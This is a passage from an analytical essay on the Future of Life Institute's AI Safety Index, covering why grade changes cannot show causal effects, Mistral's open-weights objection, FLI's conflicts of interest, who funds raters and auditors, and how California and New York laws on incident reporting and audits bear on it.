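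The higher grades may be correct, because the frameworks became more detailed in other ways and some of the retreat, such as the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to competitors, was already in place by July 2025. But a company that looked only at its letter grades would conclude that it could weaken its most important promise without lowering its grade. In its July 2026 conclusion, FLI says the companies' retreat encourages a race to the bottom.

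### Why this record can't show what the grades caused

The index may have helped even though scores fell. Companies were under heavy competitive pressure and might have abandoned more of their promises if nobody had been grading them.

The improvements may not be due to FLI's ratings, because other things changed at the same time. FLI itself links the fuller safety frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies, took effect in January 2026, after FLI advised companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and before it checked the results. Reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after its leadership changed.

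One of Meta's new promises shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Its latest framework commits it to publishing a specification of how its models should behave, and FLI gives credit for this. The EU's code of practice asks its signatories for the same thing, but Meta declined to sign it, so the index is a slightly more plausible influence. But OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such documents, so Meta may just be copying them.

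The index also grew from 33 indicators in July 2025 to 37 in July 2026, and three of the seven reviewers in July 2026 had not been on the panel a year earlier. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved within a year, although the company never published a safety framework. Some of that swing probably came from the grading.

### What better evidence looks like

When FLI released its December 2025 edition, Tegmark said that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants". Researchers know much more about the effects of grading restaurants than about the effects of grading AI companies. In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for hygiene, which restaurants displayed on cards that customers could see. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the results in 2003.

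Cities in the county made the cards compulsory at different times, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants under different rules at the same time. To measure the effect on illness, they compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California. They found that hygiene scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

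The last finding didn't hold up. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so admissions there would have fallen as the outbreak ended, with or without the cards. When they applied the same method to other southern counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

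Jin and Leslie had thousands of restaurants, a comparison group, and a measure of harm that didn't come from the graders, yet they could still mistake the end of an outbreak for the effect of a policy. FLI has seven companies with three scores each and no ungraded competitors for comparison, and it measures progress with its own grades.

FLI could get better evidence with a small experiment. For each company, it could write pairs of similarly difficult recommendations and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair to publish. A year later, someone who didn't know which ones FLI had published would check which the company had followed. Suppose companies followed exactly one recommendation in 12 of the pairs. If publication made no difference, they would have followed the published one in about six of those pairs, and the chance that they followed it in ten or more would be only 2%.

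This would test the effect of publishing advice rather than the effect of the grade itself. FLI would also have to withhold some good recommendations for a year, which might be unacceptable for urgent ones, but it could still test the less urgent ones this way.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open-source efforts. The company said that because it releases its models' weights, its business customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can build in the safety controls they need. Mistral added that it is also risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on this concentration of power.

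Mistral's complaint is fair for some of the indicators. One is whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, but stopping them is nearly impossible once they have the weights. Another is how a company discloses its system prompts, which matter less if customers write their own. The grades also fit the complaint, since Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai all release weights and are all in the bottom five.

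But openness can't explain why Mistral came last. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored more than twice as high as Mistral, and both beat xAI. Mistral also did badly on the safety benchmarks, which test the model itself. And it has no safety framework, although it promised one when it signed the same Seoul commitments as Z.ai. Mistral signed voluntarily, so it is fair to judge the company by those commitments.

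The argument about concentrated power is more serious, but it is a reason to have open models in general, and a buyer can't use it to judge whether Mistral's are safe. FLI's index doesn't measure how much outside scrutiny open weights make possible, and it probably should. A rater could also replace indicators that don't make sense for open models with ones that do, such as what testing a company does before releasing weights it can't take back.

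### Should FLI grade companies on its own survey and statement?

Two of the ten indicators under Information Sharing concern FLI's own projects: whether a company answered FLI's survey, and whether it has endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

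FLI organised the statement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Hardin (2026), writing for FLI in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, says that FLI launched it. The grading sheet describes it as an open letter endorsed by a broad coalition, without mentioning FLI's role.

The survey indicator is easy to defend because FLI publishes the companies' answers, which give the public new information about whistleblowing or outside testing. The main problem is that a company may get credit twice, once for answering and again for what it says.

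Including the statement is harder to justify. Endorsing a ban means taking a political position, which gives the public almost no information about a company's products. A company could share everything it knows about its risks and still think a ban would be unenforceable. FLI includes the statement on the grounds that endorsement publicly commits an organisation to restraint. That might justify counting it under Existential Safety, but even there a company's plans and research would be better evidence.

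These indicators could have changed the results. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead, which is equal to 0.06 points in a single domain. If reviewers gave Z.ai full marks on both indicators and Alibaba Cloud zero, the two indicators would account for the whole lead even if they made up only about 1.4% of the domain's weight.

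Anthropic may have lost more. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally and gave Anthropic a zero for not endorsing the statement, removing that indicator would raise its overall score by about 0.06 points, enough for a B-. Reviewers may have ignored the statement, but readers can't check whether they did.

FLI also has a wider conflict of interest. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and its index grades companies on how they engage with such regulation. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for its connection to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes AI regulation and has received money from OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. The criticism may be fair, but FLI is campaigning against that group's position. Axios notes that several of the panel's members share FLI's serious concerns about advanced AI.

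FLI could answer that people who study catastrophic risks usually worry about them, and that a panel of people who didn't would have its own biases. FLI also discloses its indicators and reviewers. The bias is more likely to affect how harshly FLI grades the whole industry than which companies rank highest, since Anthropic and OpenAI also had the top two scores in SaferAI's separate ratings. FLI could remove much of the doubt by dropping the statement from the index and letting another organisation choose the indicators on lobbying.

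### Who pays the rater?

FLI doesn't depend on funding from the companies it grades. Much of its money comes from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave FLI $10 million in 2015, and xAI still got an F.

Raters that run their own tests often have closer ties to the industry, because companies want to hire people who can run such tests. Gray Swan, for instance, has worked with OpenAI and Nvidia, yet it ranked an Nvidia model last for resistance to prompt injection in its December 2026 results. This is some evidence that Gray Swan doesn't protect its partners. But it is only one result, and a business relationship can influence a rating in less visible ways, such as which tests the rater builds.

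The index that Artificial Analysis launched on the same day, 1 December, shows how partners can affect what a rating covers. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying classification of risks in partnership with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from 24 other organisations, including Gray Swan. Several of these organisations develop models. Artificial Analysis says the index covers the harms its industry partners identified as most concerning.

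The first edition leaves malicious tool calls for later. These are probably the item closest to prompt injection, the test on which Nvidia's model did badly. Nothing suggests that Nvidia asked for the delay, and there are good reasons to start with simpler tests. Still, readers can't tell whether the scope was chosen for convenience or to suit a partner. Artificial Analysis could help by publishing what each partner asked it to include or leave out.

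Credit ratings show what can happen when the rated company pays for the rating. Rating agencies used to charge investors, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's when only Moody's charged issuers, but its ratings rose to match Moody's after it began charging them too. The increase was concentrated in bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had the strongest incentive to be generous.

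AI developers mostly don't order the public safety ratings of their models, but they do order testing and audits. FLI's reviewers noted that payments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI limit the independence of the companies' outside testers.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported that factories met the limits when they didn't. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. AI developers could likewise pay into a fund that an independent body controls. Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI, because there are far fewer qualified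 auditors and some already work for the developers.

### What the law adds

None of the main AI safety laws requires developers to get a published safety grade. The laws do require developers to report certain information and, in some cases, to let someone check it.

OpenAI told FLI in its survey answers that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. FLI can record this and lower the company's grade. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, regardless of their own policies. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

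Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits, according to FLI. The review panel said such laws can hold developers to account, but only if governments enforce them rigorously. An audit that a company can pass by filling in forms would add little to a grade based on public data.

Two California bills from 2025 concern the people and organisations that check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI systems and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would license independent organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield support the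 act, and Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that also backed SB 813.

Legal recognition is appealing because it would make a passing verdict much more valuable, but that value also creates a risk. If a certificate protects a company in court, the company has a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as bond issuers had with credit rating agencies. Licensing helps only if the government is willing to revoke licences. AB 1405's complaints system would address part of this problem by giving people who see a bad audit somewhere to report it.

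In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could see much of what raters can't, such as whether staff follow the safety policy. But The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) says that the companies are paying the evaluators who inspect them.

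The pledges are also voluntary, like the promises to pause that four of the leading companies have since weakened. They would be more credible if the companies signed contracts that let evaluators publish their findings without company approval and say publicly if a company ended the arrangement early. Raters could then include the findings and any early exit in their grades.
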